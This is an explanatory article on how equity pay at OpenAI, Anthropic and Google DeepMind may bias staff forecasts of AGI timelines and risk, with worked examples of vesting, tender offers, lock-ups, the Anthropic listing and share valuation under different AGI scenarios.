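# Equity compensation at frontier AI companies as a financial stake in near-term AGI

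## Equity pay, AGI timelines and the suspected bias

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general AI models. They pay their staff partly in equity, which includes shares, options to buy shares, and other holdings whose value follows the company's. Employees who study the technology's dangers receive equity, as do those who build and sell the products. Critics suspect that this pay affects what employees believe, or at least what they say, about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do.

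Suppose a safety researcher works at one of these companies, and the shares her employer gave her make up most of her wealth. A parliamentary committee asks her when she expects AGI and how dangerous it will be. She answers that AGI will probably arrive within five years and that a catastrophe is unlikely if companies take reasonable care. Both parts of her answer suit a shareholder, because a near date makes the company look close to something enormously valuable, and a low risk gives the government little reason to stop it. But she may also be right, and she may have held the same views before she owned any shares.

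### AGI, timelines and safety staff

AGI here means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. OpenAI's Charter defines it slightly more strictly, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". There are many other definitions. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) bases its definition on the cognitive abilities that well-educated people commonly have, and deliberately leaves out economic value. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) collects several definitions, including one that compares AI with experts in each field instead of typical workers. The test in that definition is whether AI could automate almost all remote cognitive work.

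A system could meet an easy definition of AGI years before a hard one. So two people who expect the same technical progress can give quite different dates, and someone who wants an earlier date can get one by choosing an easier definition, without changing their beliefs about the technology.

An AGI timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date AGI arrives. People usually quote only one or two points from it, most often the median, the date by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by 80,000 Hours, reports that in February 2026 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave AGI, on average, a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Quoting only the median would leave out the one-in-four chance of a much earlier arrival. The forecasts also depend on how Metaculus defines AGI. Its definition requires robotic skills,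 which an AI could lack and still do most office work, but does not require the ability to carry out long projects independently.

Safety staff study, measure or reduce the risks of their company's AI systems. One might test whether a new model can help a user break into a computer network, while another might look for ways to stop a model from deceiving its users. Some are risk evaluators, who help decide whether a model is safe to train further or release. If an evaluator says no, the company may lose months of sales, which may lower the value of everyone's shares, including her own.

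### One grant, from award to sale

The invented researcher's job offer included a salary and 4,000 restricted stock units, each of which would turn into one share once she had earned it. The company was still private and valued its shares at $100, so the award was worth $400,000 on paper. Under its vesting schedule, which sets when granted equity becomes the employee's own, she would receive 1,000 shares after a year and then 250 every three months until the end of the fourth year. If she had left after eleven months, she would have received no shares.

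At the two-year mark she owns 2,000 shares and can expect another 2,000 if she stays. The company is private, so she cannot sell her shares on a public market. She can sell some when the company organises a tender offer, which lets staff sell part of their equity at a set price. This one pays $250 a share, and each employee may sell a fifth of their vested shares. She sells 400 shares for $100,000 before tax. At the same price, the 1,600 she keeps are worth $400,000, and the 2,000 still to vest would be worth another $500,000.

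If the committee called her that month and her evidence led to a rule that cut the share price by 30%, she would lose $270,000 on paper, more than half of it on shares she does not yet own.

Two years later the rest has vested, she holds 3,600 shares, and the company lists on the stock market at $400 a share. Her stake is worth $1.44 million, but she still cannot sell because of a lock-up, which limits how much insiders, including ordinary employees, may sell for a period after a listing. According to *Initial public offerings lockup agreements*, a US government guide for investors, most lock-ups last 180 days, and the price may drop as the end approaches because investors expect many shares to be sold. In this invented case, the price drops to $300. She sells everything on the first day she can and receives $1.08 million, $360,000 less than her shares were worth at the listing.

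Lock-ups exist partly to stop too many shares reaching the market at once. The law firm Cooley's guide *Early lock up releases overview and trends* (2025) gives another reason: new investors dislike seeing insiders rush to sell, because it could mean they doubt the company's prospects. Some newer agreements let employees sell sooner. A safety researcher might want to sell so that the share price doesn't influence her judgement, but to outsiders her sale would look the same as a loss of confidence.

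Other forms of equity pay respond differently to changes in a company's value. An option gives the holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price. If that price is $100 and the market price is $250, exercising the option gains her $150. If the market price falls by 30%, to $175, her gain falls by half, to $75. OpenAI formerly used profit participation units, which are claims on a portion of future profits instead of on stock.

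### How a stake and an early date could go together

If people with equity in AI companies predict earlier dates for AGI than people without it, at least four things could explain the difference, and only some of them involve anyone being wrong.

The bias could come from a contract. An employer can make a departing employee's equity depend on a non-disparagement clause, which forbids her to criticise the company. OpenAI's exit agreements became a public controversy in 2024 over a threat of this kind. Such a clause removes the harshest critics from the public discussion without changing their opinions, so the people who still speak sound calmer than the staff as a whole. It probably has little effect on the dates people predict, because "AGI by 2030" disparages nobody, though "My former employer is not ready for AGI by 2030" might count as disparagement.

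An employee can also adjust what she says to help the share price, even if no clause forces her to. She might privately expect AGI in 2040 but say 2030 because investors are listening, or keep her doubts about a safety test to herself until a funding round has closed. A better forecasting method would not help, because her beliefs may already be accurate and the problem is what she wants. Joe Carlsmith (2025) makes the same distinction in *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, a post and discussion about his move from the grant-maker to the AI company. He writes that equity can bias a safety evaluation, but can also leave a person with interests that differ from the world's.

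Motivated belief, a sincere belief shifted towards what the believer would like to be true, is harder to detect. The evidence about AGI is ambiguous enough to allow it. A researcher might take an impressive test result at face value but spend an afternoon looking for the flaw in a disappointing one, and she could defend both choices to a colleague. Over two years, this habit could shift her median forecast for AGI's arrival without her ever lying. The direction of the shift is less clear than critics tend to assume. As a shareholder she may hope for AGI soon, but if she also thinks AGI might kill her family, she has a strong reason to hope it is far off. Her motives don't conflict in the same way over how dangerous AGI is, since nearly everyone would like the danger to be small and her shares give her one more reason to want that.

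The remaining explanation is a selection effect, a difference between groups that comes from who joins or stays. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that a person's timeline depends partly on knowledge of AI and partly on other things, such as general optimism, and that optimists about AI progress are more likely to enter the field. It concludes that experts will tend to give earlier dates than randomly chosen people would if they knew as much. Equity should strengthen this sorting. Someone who expects AGI within a few years may see an offer heavy in shares as a bargain, while a sceptic with the same skills would rather have cash from another employer. Shareholders then have shorter timelines than everyone else, even though owning shares has not changed their views.

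This kind of sorting does not necessarily make any individual's forecast worse. AI Impacts points out that it becomes a problem when the public hears many more predictions from one group than from another. Insiders may also give earlier dates because they know more, which is hard to rule out.

### Held and voiced, date and danger

These explanations differ in how they affect the timeline a person believes and the one she gives to a committee, a journalist or her own managers. A contract or a calculated silence makes what she says differ from what she believes. Motivated belief changes the timeline she believes, which she then gives in good faith. Under pure selection, she already believed in the early date before she applied for the job.

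A private diary would settle much of this. If it contradicts her testimony, something is distorting what she says. If the two agree but both changed after the equity grant, we can suspect motivated belief, though she may simply have learned something at work. If the early AGI date already appears in entries from before the job offer, the equity did not cause it. Researchers rarely have evidence this good. Most of the available evidence concerns the timelines people state, so a claim about what they believe needs a further argument.

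Carlsmith took separate precautions to protect what he could say and what he believed. He agreed with Anthropic that it would need to approve only writing specifically about his work there, and that he could publish freely on other subjects if he made clear he spoke for himself. Since no agreement could protect his beliefs, he planned to stay in touch with people of varied views and to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave the company or see its equity lose value. He also worried that the company might be an echo chamber, which makes it harder to blame equity for a change in beliefs. If a researcher's AGI timeline shortens after a year there, conversations with colleagues may explain it as well as her shares would, since researchers paid only in cash have those conversations too.

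A second distinction is between a biased date and a biased estimate of danger. The researcher in the opening case said both "soon" and "probably safe", but a financial stake could distort either answer without affecting the other. Someone might give an honest median of 2032 but lower their stated chance of catastrophe from 20% to 5%, while someone else might exaggerate how close AGI is but be frank about the danger. Even "soon and very dangerous" could lower the share price by inviting regulation or raise it by convincing some listeners that the product is powerful. We therefore can't infer much about whether equity holders understate the risk from evidence that they name early dates. Bias in the danger estimate is the more pressing worry for a risk evaluator, because that estimate bears directly on whether the company releases a model.

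### A conflict of interest is a situation

The hypothetical researcher has a conflict of interest even if her equity doesn't affect her judgement. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, written by a committee on medicine, defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest, such as money, will unduly influence judgement about a primary one, such as sound research. Saying that she has a conflict therefore describes her position without judging her character. The committee also denies that money corrupts more than ambition or friendship does. Policies focus on money largely because it is easier to measure and regulate.

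People in her position often reply that others should judge their work and ignore their shares. The National Academies committee answers that most people affected by a professional's decision cannot judge it, and that those who can may not be able to until the damage is done. This also applies to AGI forecasts, since nobody in 2026 can fully score a forecast for 2035, and there may never be a conclusive test of an estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

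A person can admit the conflict without conceding anything more. Holden Karnofsky, whose wife was president of an AI company and held equity in it, did this in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*. He wrote that he had a significant conflict of interest that would not go away, and that he was trying to reduce AI risk despite it. He doubted that giving up her equity would make much difference, since he could hardly claim impartiality while married to the company's president.

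Even actual bias does not make a claim false. Rejecting a forecast merely because the forecaster profits from it is a fallacy called an appeal to motive. The same argument could be used against an academic who has spent ten years calling AGI distant and whose reputation depends on a late date. 80,000 Hours makes this point about the heads of AI companies. Their forecasts are easy to dismiss because the job selects for optimists and they have funds to raise, but they also see the next generation of systems before anyone else, and their record on recent progress is among the best, even if they have erred on the side of optimism. Suspicion is a good reason to ask the researcher for her evidence, but it is no guide to how far to correct her date. If owning shares shifted her date by six months, a listener who adds ten years to be safe makes a much larger error than she did.

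## What the companies grant and what it has been worth

How far equity might sway a researcher's judgement depends on how much money she has at stake and whether she could sell before the outcome is known. Both differ a good deal between companies. Until October 2025, OpenAI's staff held capped claims on future profits, which they could sell only when the company arranged a sale. Anthropic gave its early staff options that cost almost nothing to exercise, and it listed on the stock market in November 2026 at $83 a share. Google DeepMind's staff own stock in Alphabet, a conglomerate that would be very large even without them.

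### OpenAI's profit participation units

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, which has no owners and therefore no shares to hand out. In March 2019 it set up a company under the nonprofit's control, OpenAI LP, to raise money from investors and reward staff. In this "capped-profit" company, as OpenAI called it, investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. In its announcement OpenAI set the limit for first-round investors at 100 times their investment and said it expected lower multiples in later rounds.

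OpenAI gave employees claims on its future profits, called profit participation units (PPUs). The company had no profits to distribute, so in practice a unit was worth what an outside investor would pay for it.

The 2019 announcement said that employees' returns were capped, as investors' were, but gave no multiple for employees. Levels.fyi, a website that collects data on technology pay, told job candidates that a grant of PPUs could grow to at most ten times its original value. This figure is less reliable than the hundredfold cap on investors' returns because it comes from a pay site rather than a contract OpenAI published.

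If the tenfold cap is right, an employee with a $400,000 grant would have $4 million if OpenAI's value grew tenfold. She would have the same amount if it grew a hundredfold, whereas ordinary stock would have brought her $40 million. She had the same reason as any shareholder to want the company to do well until her grant reached the cap, after which further success added nothing to her wealth. OpenAI's leaders intended this because they thought AGI might create far more value than any existing company had, and they wanted most of that value to go to the nonprofit.

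OpenAI's PPUs had no public market, and employees needed the company's consent to transfer them, so those who wanted to sell had to wait for a tender offer. OpenAI decided when to hold one, who could take part and how much each person could sell. Its agreements also let it cancel units or bar former staff from a sale, and these powers became the subject of the 2024 dispute over exit agreements.

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI replaced this structure and became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, took about 26% of the stock and Microsoft about 27%. Current and former employees and the other investors held the remaining 47%. Ordinary stock replaced PPUs, and returns were no longer capped. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had given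 staff the reason in May 2025, saying that a capped structure made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI but made less sense with many strong competitors.

The end of the caps could matter a great deal to long-serving staff. The earliest holdings had risen more than a hundredfold in seven years, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*, which relays *Wall Street Journal* reporting. A tenfold cap would have limited that gain to about a tenth of its size. The conversion also means that if AGI makes OpenAI many times more valuable than it is today, as some current employees may expect, they keep their full share of the increase.

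### OpenAI's tender offers

OpenAI held three large tender offers between late 2024 and the summer of 2026, according to Walter (2026) in *OpenAI-Aktie*, an article for the German financial site finanzen.net.

| Tender offer | Amount sold | Valuation of OpenAI | Who bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | $1.5 billion | $157 billion | Outside investors |
| October 2025 | $6.6 billion | $500 billion | Outside investors |
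| August 2026 | About $7 billion | $852 billion | OpenAI |

Staff were still selling PPUs in the first two sales, since the October 2025 sale closed a few weeks before the conversion. Press reports nevertheless describe all three as share sales. The company's valuation rose more than fivefold over the period. The value of an individual holding rose by less, because part of the increase is cash from new investors, who received new stock in return. The March 2026 funding round alone raised $122 billion.

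More than 600 current and former employees sold OpenAI shares in October 2025, The Decoder reports. OpenAI had raised the limit on what one person could sell from $10 million to $30 million at the request of investors who wanted more stock, and about 75 people sold the full $30 million. Together they received about $2.25 billion, roughly a third of the total, and the other sellers averaged roughly $8 million each. Sellers must have held their equity for at least two years, so many were selling for the first time since ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and no one who had joined during 2024 could sell.

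Thrive Capital, SoftBank and other investors bought the equity sold in the two earlier rounds. In the August 2026 sale, Walter writes, OpenAI bought back the equity with its own money, at the valuation investors had agreed in March. The staff who sold received cash, but the price is weaker evidence of the equity's value because no outside buyer had tested it for five months.

Employees cash out only part of their holdings in a tender offer, and they keep receiving new grants. *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* calculation of that average for 2025, when OpenAI had about 4,000 staff. Stock compensation therefore totaled about $6 billion, or 46% of the company's revenue that year. Google's average before it went public in 2004 was about a sixth as much, adjusted for inflation. Salaries for many OpenAI jobs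 start a little above $200,000, so stock may well be the larger part of a typical employee's pay, though a few very large grants could pull the average far above what most employees receive.

The company's two best-known people have very different stakes in it. Altman owns no equity in OpenAI and took a salary of about $76,000 in 2024. Greg Brockman, its president, said in court that his shares were worth roughly $30 billion.

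OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026. It gave no date, saying that some of its plans were easier to carry out as a private company. In September Altman said the company had delayed the listing, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* Until it lists, OpenAI's staff depend on the company to arrange sales of their equity, as they did when they held PPUs.

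### Anthropic's options

Anthropic paid its early staff mainly in options with a very low exercise price, the fixed sum the holder pays for each share. The average exercise price was $0.52 for options that staff had received by the end of 2023 and had not yet exercised, according to a Reuters report on the company's filing, carried in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic IPO set to make thousands of employees millionaires* (2026). The average for options granted in 2024 was $1.30, according to the same report in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

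An employee with 10,000 options at $0.52 pays $5,200 to exercise them all. At the listing price of $83, her shares are worth $830,000, so she gains $824,800 before tax. The Romanian news agency Mediafax does the same calculation and rounds the gain to $825,000. Her gain then changed substantially over two weeks as the share price moved.

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Gain on 10,000 options at $0.52 |
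|---|---|---|
| 18 November, listing price | $83.00 | $824,800 |
| 19 November, first day's close | $97.17 | $966,500 |
| 25 November, low during trading | $73.85 | $733,300 |
| 3 December, close | $121.04 | $1,205,200 |

CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* gives the low. UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq start*, which relays CNBC, gives the 3 December price, the latest included here.

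In the previous section's invented example, an option with an exercise price of $100 lost half its value when a $250 share fell by 30%. Anthropic's early options have an exercise price so close to zero that a 30% fall from $83 would cut the gain on them by just over 30%, so holding them is practically the same as owning shares. The price would have to fall by more than 99% before they became worthless. An employee whose options have a high exercise price would lose a larger proportion of her gain when the share price fell, but the early employee has far more dollars to lose.

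Anthropic's employees together hold equity worth $232 billion, or roughly $44 million for each of 5,300 employees, according to *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026). *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites the filing's count of about 1.8 billion options, at an average exercise price of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion other equity awards. At $83 a share, the options are worth about $144 billion after the cost of exercising them, and the other awards are worth about $91 billion. The sum of these rounded figures is close to Fore's total.

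On 30 September option holders had paper gains of $119 billion. About $73 billion of that had vested, and they would receive the other $46 billion only if they stayed. Andrew Benson, who runs Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, says in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper* that very few people have left Anthropic and that staff understand what they could give up by leaving. His business depends on interest in such shares, but his observation is consistent with these figures.

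Anthropic also grants restricted stock units. The accounts suggest these depended on the listing as well as length of service. If Anthropic had listed on 30 June, it would have immediately booked $2.9 billion of expense for them, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. It had a further $23.7 billion of expense to recognise for all the units it had granted, over about two years on average.

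Before the listing, Anthropic staff could sell shares through tender offers, as OpenAI staff could. In April 2026 Anthropic completed a tender offer for about 180 million shares at $25.91 each, or about $4.66 billion in total. An employee who sold 10,000 shares received about $259,000. By 3 December those shares were worth $1.21 million. If she had sold them so that the share price would affect her judgement less, she gave up more than $950,000, though she could not have known the price would rise, and it might as easily have fallen.

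### When Anthropic's staff can sell

Anthropic let its non-founder employees sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, instead of imposing the usual 180-day lock-up. It will let them sell up to another 35% after it publishes its 2026 results in early 2027, so they must keep at least 55% beyond that date. If all her options had vested, the employee with 10,000 options could have sold 1,000 shares on the first day and made $96,650 before tax at the closing price. The gain on her other 9,000 options, none of which she could sell, would then have fallen by about $210,000 in four trading days and risen by about $425,000 in the week after.

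The founders have a longer lock-up, which generally lasts until Anthropic publishes its results for the third quarter of 2027 or until a year after the prospectus, whichever comes first. They may transfer up to 29% of their holdings about six months earlier. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* takes this schedule from the prospectus.

After the two early windows, most employees may sell only under a plan governed by US securities rule 10b5-1, a restriction that other companies usually reserve for senior executives. According to Mint, an employee commits in writing to the number of shares, the price and the date of each sale. Employees can set up a plan only in a five-day window around the company's quarterly results. US regulators require at least 30 days between making a plan and the first sale, and Anthropic requires 60 from many of its staff. The restriction is meant to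 prevent insider trading, and it also allows managers to discuss sensitive business matters openly with the whole company.

The plan affects a risk evaluator in two ways. Suppose she learns in March that a new model has failed an important safety test. She cannot sell on that knowledge, and unless she has already scheduled a sale under an earlier plan, she will still own all her shares when the failure becomes public. Her money therefore remains tied to the decision she is helping to make. But a plan also keeps her sales from looking like a loss of confidence, because outsiders can infer little about her current views from a sale she arranged two months ago. She could commit to selling a fixed number of shares every quarter and steadily reduce her stake without alarming anyone.

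Anthropic's employees have voting rights as well as a financial stake in the company. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in October, describes a special Class E stock that gives employees other than the founders a vote on a few matters but no claim on money. The ordinary shares that staff own also carry votes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board. Anthropic therefore expects the people who choose most of its directors to have no financial stake in it, but does not expect this of the employees who test its models.

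Shareholders can abolish the trust if all seven founders agree and holders of a majority of voting shares support them. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, told NPR that in a dispute over whether to hold back a model, founders and employees could ally against the trustees and neutralise their control. Nobody has attempted this. Employees' equity could therefore affect a safety decision through a vote, even if it never affected anyone's estimate of the danger.

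### How many millionaires

In the week of the listing, newspapers published several counts of Anthropic's new millionaires that appear to contradict each other. The counts come from outside firms' own models, because Anthropic's filing lists totals for the whole workforce but not each employee's holdings. Reuters could not verify the counts.

| Source of the estimate | Who is counted | Holding | Number |
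|---|---|---|---|
| Sacra, a research firm | Current and former staff, vested equity only | At least $1 million | About 2,800 |
| Hill | Current staff | More than $1 million | About 5,100 |
| Hill | Current staff | More than $10 million | About 2,800 |
| Hill | Staff other than founders | At least $100 million | 598 |
| CNBC | Early hires | At least $100 million | At least 400 |

Reuters reported Sacra's figure before trading began. After the first day of trading, CNN reported Hill's counts of people above $1 million and $10 million, which Mint repeats. Both firms' results include the number 2,800, but for Sacra it is the number of people with at least $1 million, and for Hill the number with more than $10 million. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* compares the two and calls Sacra's the lower estimate.

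The two counts may conflict less than they seem to. Sacra counted only vested equity and assumed a valuation of $1.35 trillion, below the $1.5 trillion at which Anthropic listed. Hill appears to have counted everything an employee had been granted. The difference matters a lot at a company that grew from about 940 people at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026. If Anthropic uses the common rule that nothing vests in the first year, someone who joined in January 2026 could have a $3 million grant but no vested equity, and would be a millionaire only in Hill's count. Hill's measure is probably more useful for questions about bias, since an employee waiting for $3 million to vest has an interest in the share price even before she owns the shares.

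All these figures are paper values before tax, and the holders could not sell most of the equity. The figures also depend on the date. Using the filing's rounded share counts, the staff's combined holding was worth about $210 billion at the low on 25 November and about $345 billion at the close on 3 December, a rise of about $135 billion, or about $25 million per employee, in just over a week. Few employees are close to the average. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, for example, received 14 million options in 2024 at $1.30, and at the listing price his gain on those alone was over $1.1 billion.

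### Google DeepMind and stock in a conglomerate

Google DeepMind has no shares of its own. Its staff receive stock in Alphabet, Google's parent company, which earns most of its revenue from advertising and also sells cloud computing, phones and video subscriptions. Alphabet has long been publicly traded, so staff can sell vested shares on ordinary trading days, subject to the company's insider trading rules, and those who keep their shares do so largely by choice.

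Each dollar of her equity also depends less on DeepMind's success. Suppose that 90% of one company's value depends on its AI programme, compared with 20% of a conglomerate's. These percentages are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones precisely. A researcher at each company receives a grant worth $400,000. If the AI programme doubles in value and nothing else changes, the first researcher gains $360,000 and the second gains $80,000. If regulators shut both programmes down, each researcher loses as much as she would have gained. The researcher at the conglomerate would need a grant of $1.8 million to have the same amount at stake as the other researcher.

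Cameron calls Anthropic one of the few "pure-play" AI companies, meaning that investors who buy its stock are buying AI and little else. OpenAI is another. AI researchers at Meta and xAI, like those at DeepMind, receive stock in companies that also have other businesses. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, launches rockets and sells satellite internet.

The real comparison is more complicated than the invented one. Alphabet builds its AI models into its search engine and cloud services, so the models' success affects far more than one division. Their success could also hurt some of Alphabet's other businesses, for instance if people ask a chatbot for a hotel and never see the advertisements beside a search result. Alphabet also owns part of Anthropic, which gives DeepMind's staff a small interest in a rival. A senior researcher with a very large grant at Alphabet could easily have more money depending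 on AI than a recent hire at Anthropic.

A conglomerate's stock also has less room to grow. A share that an Anthropic employee could buy for $0.52 was worth 160 times that at the listing. Alphabet is already worth trillions of dollars, so its stock could not plausibly rise that much in a few years. Anthropic's case is unusual. SpaceX's listing in June 2026, after more than twenty years as a private company, reportedly made millionaires of about 4,400 of its 22,000 employees, or 20%. Hill's estimate for Anthropic, which was five years old, is 96%.

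### Equity for safety staff

The companies do not publish grants by type of job, so the equity of safety staff can't be compared directly with that of other employees. The available evidence suggests that safety staff get equity on the same terms as everyone else. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness to lead its work on measuring and guarding against catastrophic risks from new models. The listing offered $555,000 a year plus equity, which gives the person assessing the models a stake in the company that makes them.

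Anthropic offered equity to staff far from research. In May 2024 it advertised for an administrative business partner to manage executives' calendars, arrange conferences and process expense claims. The salary was $140,000 to $190,000, and the advertisement described equity as "a major component of the total compensation". Given such broad eligibility, the company would have needed a special policy to withhold equity from safety researchers, and there is no sign of one. Joe Carlsmith also planned to arrange his finances so that he could bear a fall in Anthropic's equity, which implies that he expected to hold some. The selling rules apply to employees generally, with no reported exemption for people who evaluate models. The company matches employees' donations of shares to charity, and that scheme is also open to all staff.

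Equal terms can still produce very unequal stakes. Benson told CNN that "being early is more important" than being senior for an Anthropic employee's finances. Someone who joined in a junior role in 2022 may now hold more than an executive who arrived in 2026. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic as a small laboratory focused on safety, so many of its early hires presumably came to work on safety. If they stayed, some of the largest fortunes among its staff belong to people whose job includes telling the company when a model is too dangerous to release.

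## How the value of a stake depends on when AGI arrives

People who worry about equity pay are only partly right in their usual assumption that the sooner AGI comes, the richer a shareholder in an AI company will be. The price an employee gets for her shares depends on what buyers believe about AGI on the day she sells, and they may be badly wrong. The value of that money to her then depends on what she can still do with it.

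### The true date and the date buyers believe in

Suppose a company's shares will be worth $300 each if AGI arrives within five years and $50 if it doesn't. Buyers who put the chance of early AGI at 20% will pay $100, because 20% of $300 is $60 and 80% of $50 is $40. (This ignores interest and assumes that buyers don't mind risk.) If they raise their estimate to 40%, they will pay $150. Each extra percentage point adds $2.50 to the price.

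This calculation does not use the true date of AGI's arrival. Suppose AGI is really fifteen years away, but buyers put the chance at 40% after an impressive demonstration. An employee who sells that week gets $150 for a share that will turn out to be worth $50. If AGI is really four years away and buyers stay sceptical, she gets $100 for a share that would have been worth $300. Until AGI arrives, the true date can affect the price only through evidence that buyers notice, such as a model that performs better than they expected.

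Her own belief doesn't move the price either, but it determines whether she should sell. If she puts the chance at 60%, a share is worth $200 to her and she should refuse $100. A colleague who puts it at 5% values the share at $62.50 and should take the money. He also has more to gain from talking up AGI before the sale, because a higher price benefits him right away. She plans to keep her shares, so she doesn't yet need others to agree with her. People who privately think AGI is far off may therefore be the most tempted to exaggerate how close it is.

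A new hire may want share buyers to doubt that AGI is near, because a lower share price can get her more shares. If the company has promised her $400,000 of stock at the share price on her start date, she gets 4,000 shares at $100 each but only about 2,667 at $150.

Andrew Ho, a researcher who left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months, publicly disagreed with the buyers. Roytburg (2026) reports in *‘I’m just stuck’* that Ho held about $700,000 in shares that he could not sell until OpenAI had listed and a lock-up had ended. He advised former colleagues to sell in a tender offer if they could, because he thought the valuation was unlikely to double after the listing and might well halve. He said most investors and colleagues were comfortable with the price because they expected AI systems to begin improving themselves soon, an expectation he did not share. His view ran against his interest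 as a shareholder, but he had also just founded a company to sell training data for work that he says models still do badly.

### How useful money is after AGI

The $200 figure assumes that a dollar will be as useful to the employee after AGI as it is today. In the operating agreement for its capped-profit subsidiary, OpenAI warned investors that it might be hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world" and advised them to view an investment in the spirit of a donation. Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law, told 80,000 Hours that the agreement also disclaimed any obligation to make a profit.

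NDTV's *Would AGI Make Money Obsolete?* reported the passage as a warning that AGI may make money obsolete, which goes further than OpenAI's wording. Because the passage also protects the company against disappointed investors, it is weak evidence of what OpenAI's leaders expected. The passage did not deter many investors, and SoftBank led a funding round that valued the company at $300 billion.

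Suppose the employee thinks money will be half as useful to her after AGI, perhaps because many of the things she wants will be cheap. The $300 then counts as $150, and her value for the share falls from $200 to $110. Suppose she also thinks that in a fifth of the outcomes with early AGI, money will be of no use to her at all, because she is dead or because nobody needs it any more. Her value is now:

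60% × 80% × $150 + 40% × $50 = $72 + $20 = $92

She thinks early AGI is three times as likely as the buyers do, and she should still sell to them at $100.

In this calculation, a catastrophe and a paradise have the same effect, because an extra dollar is worthless both to people who have died and to people who already have everything they want. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, call these outcomes "doom" and "bliss" and show that investors' beliefs about the two cannot be told apart in a simple model of asset prices.

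Selling is the right choice only if she uses the $100 before AGI arrives, for example to buy a house, give to charity or take a few years off. If she puts it in the bank, it will lose its usefulness in the same outcomes as the shares would. By the same calculation, it is then worth only $64 to her now, and she would do better to keep the shares.

Money could also matter more after AGI. Maresca (2025) models an economy in which a household's wealth when AGI arrives helps determine its share of the automated labour, so households accept poor returns to build up wealth beforehand. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), which is described in its own abstract as AI-generated, treats AI stocks as insurance for investors who fear that AI will take away their livelihoods. An AI researcher whose job could disappear may well want that insurance. If she thinks a dollar will be 1.5 times as useful after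 AGI, and ignores the outcomes in which it is worthless, the share is worth $290 to her. With the same AGI timeline, she could therefore value the share at $92 or $290, depending on how much she expects money to matter after AGI, which nobody yet knows.

### Rivals, dilution and ordinary revenue

The example also assumes that this company builds AGI, keeps the profits and needs no more capital, and that the employee can sell when she likes. The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others as they were in the original case, with money fully useful.

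| Change to the example | Share if AGI comes within five years | Share if not | Value to an employee who believes 60% | Price from buyers who believe 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $300 | $50 | $200 | $100 |
| A rival is as likely to win | $160 on average | $50 | $116 | $72 |
| A quarter more shares | $240 | $40 | $160 | $80 |
| Competition removes most of the profit | $80 | $50 | $68 | $56 |
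| Half the early-AGI cases come before vesting, and she loses the shares | $150 on average, to her | $50 | $110 | $100 |
| A cap of $150 on returns | $150 | $50 | $110 | $70 |
| Ordinary revenue grows strongly | $300 | $150 | $240 | $180 |

In the table, a share in the losing company is worth $20 if a rival builds AGI first, less than if AGI had not come at all, because the company's customers leave for the better product. With these numbers, a company needs at least an 11% chance of winning for early AGI to help its shareholders. Staff at a company that has fallen far behind would have a financial reason to hope for a delay. The blogger Zvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI.

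Dilution leaves each existing share with a smaller part of the company. The table assumes the company's total value already includes whatever the new investment paid for, so issuing 25% more shares makes each share worth 20% less. Zvi puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, compared with $131 billion on hand, and expects it to need more. Revenue and loans could cover much of the gap, but the company may also sell new shares.

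Several companies might also build AGI within months of one another and cut prices until little profit is left. An employee who predicted the date correctly would then hold a share worth $80. Ho fears something similar even without AGI, because cheaper competitors can catch up by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's output. The leading companies then keep paying more for advantages that don't last. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the cloud companies Anthropic relies on for computing also compete with it by selling their own AI models.

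Vesting matters because AGI might arrive before an employee owns her shares, and a company that no longer needs her work could let her go. If buyers lower their estimate of the chance of early AGI from 40% to 20% during a lock-up, she gets $100 a share instead of $150. An employee who can first sell in six months should care much more about what buyers will think then than about whether AGI comes in 2032 or 2038.

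A cap like the one on OpenAI's former units limits how much the holder can gain from AGI, and strong ordinary revenue makes AGI less important to the share price. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, and Zvi gives $16.8 billion for the third quarter alone. This revenue came from models that already existed. In the table's last row, such revenue raises the price from $100 to $180 without any change in beliefs about AGI, and each extra percentage point of belief then adds only $1.50.

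An outsider who sees a price of $180 can't tell whether buyers expect good ordinary sales and a 20% chance of early AGI, or poor sales and a 52% chance.

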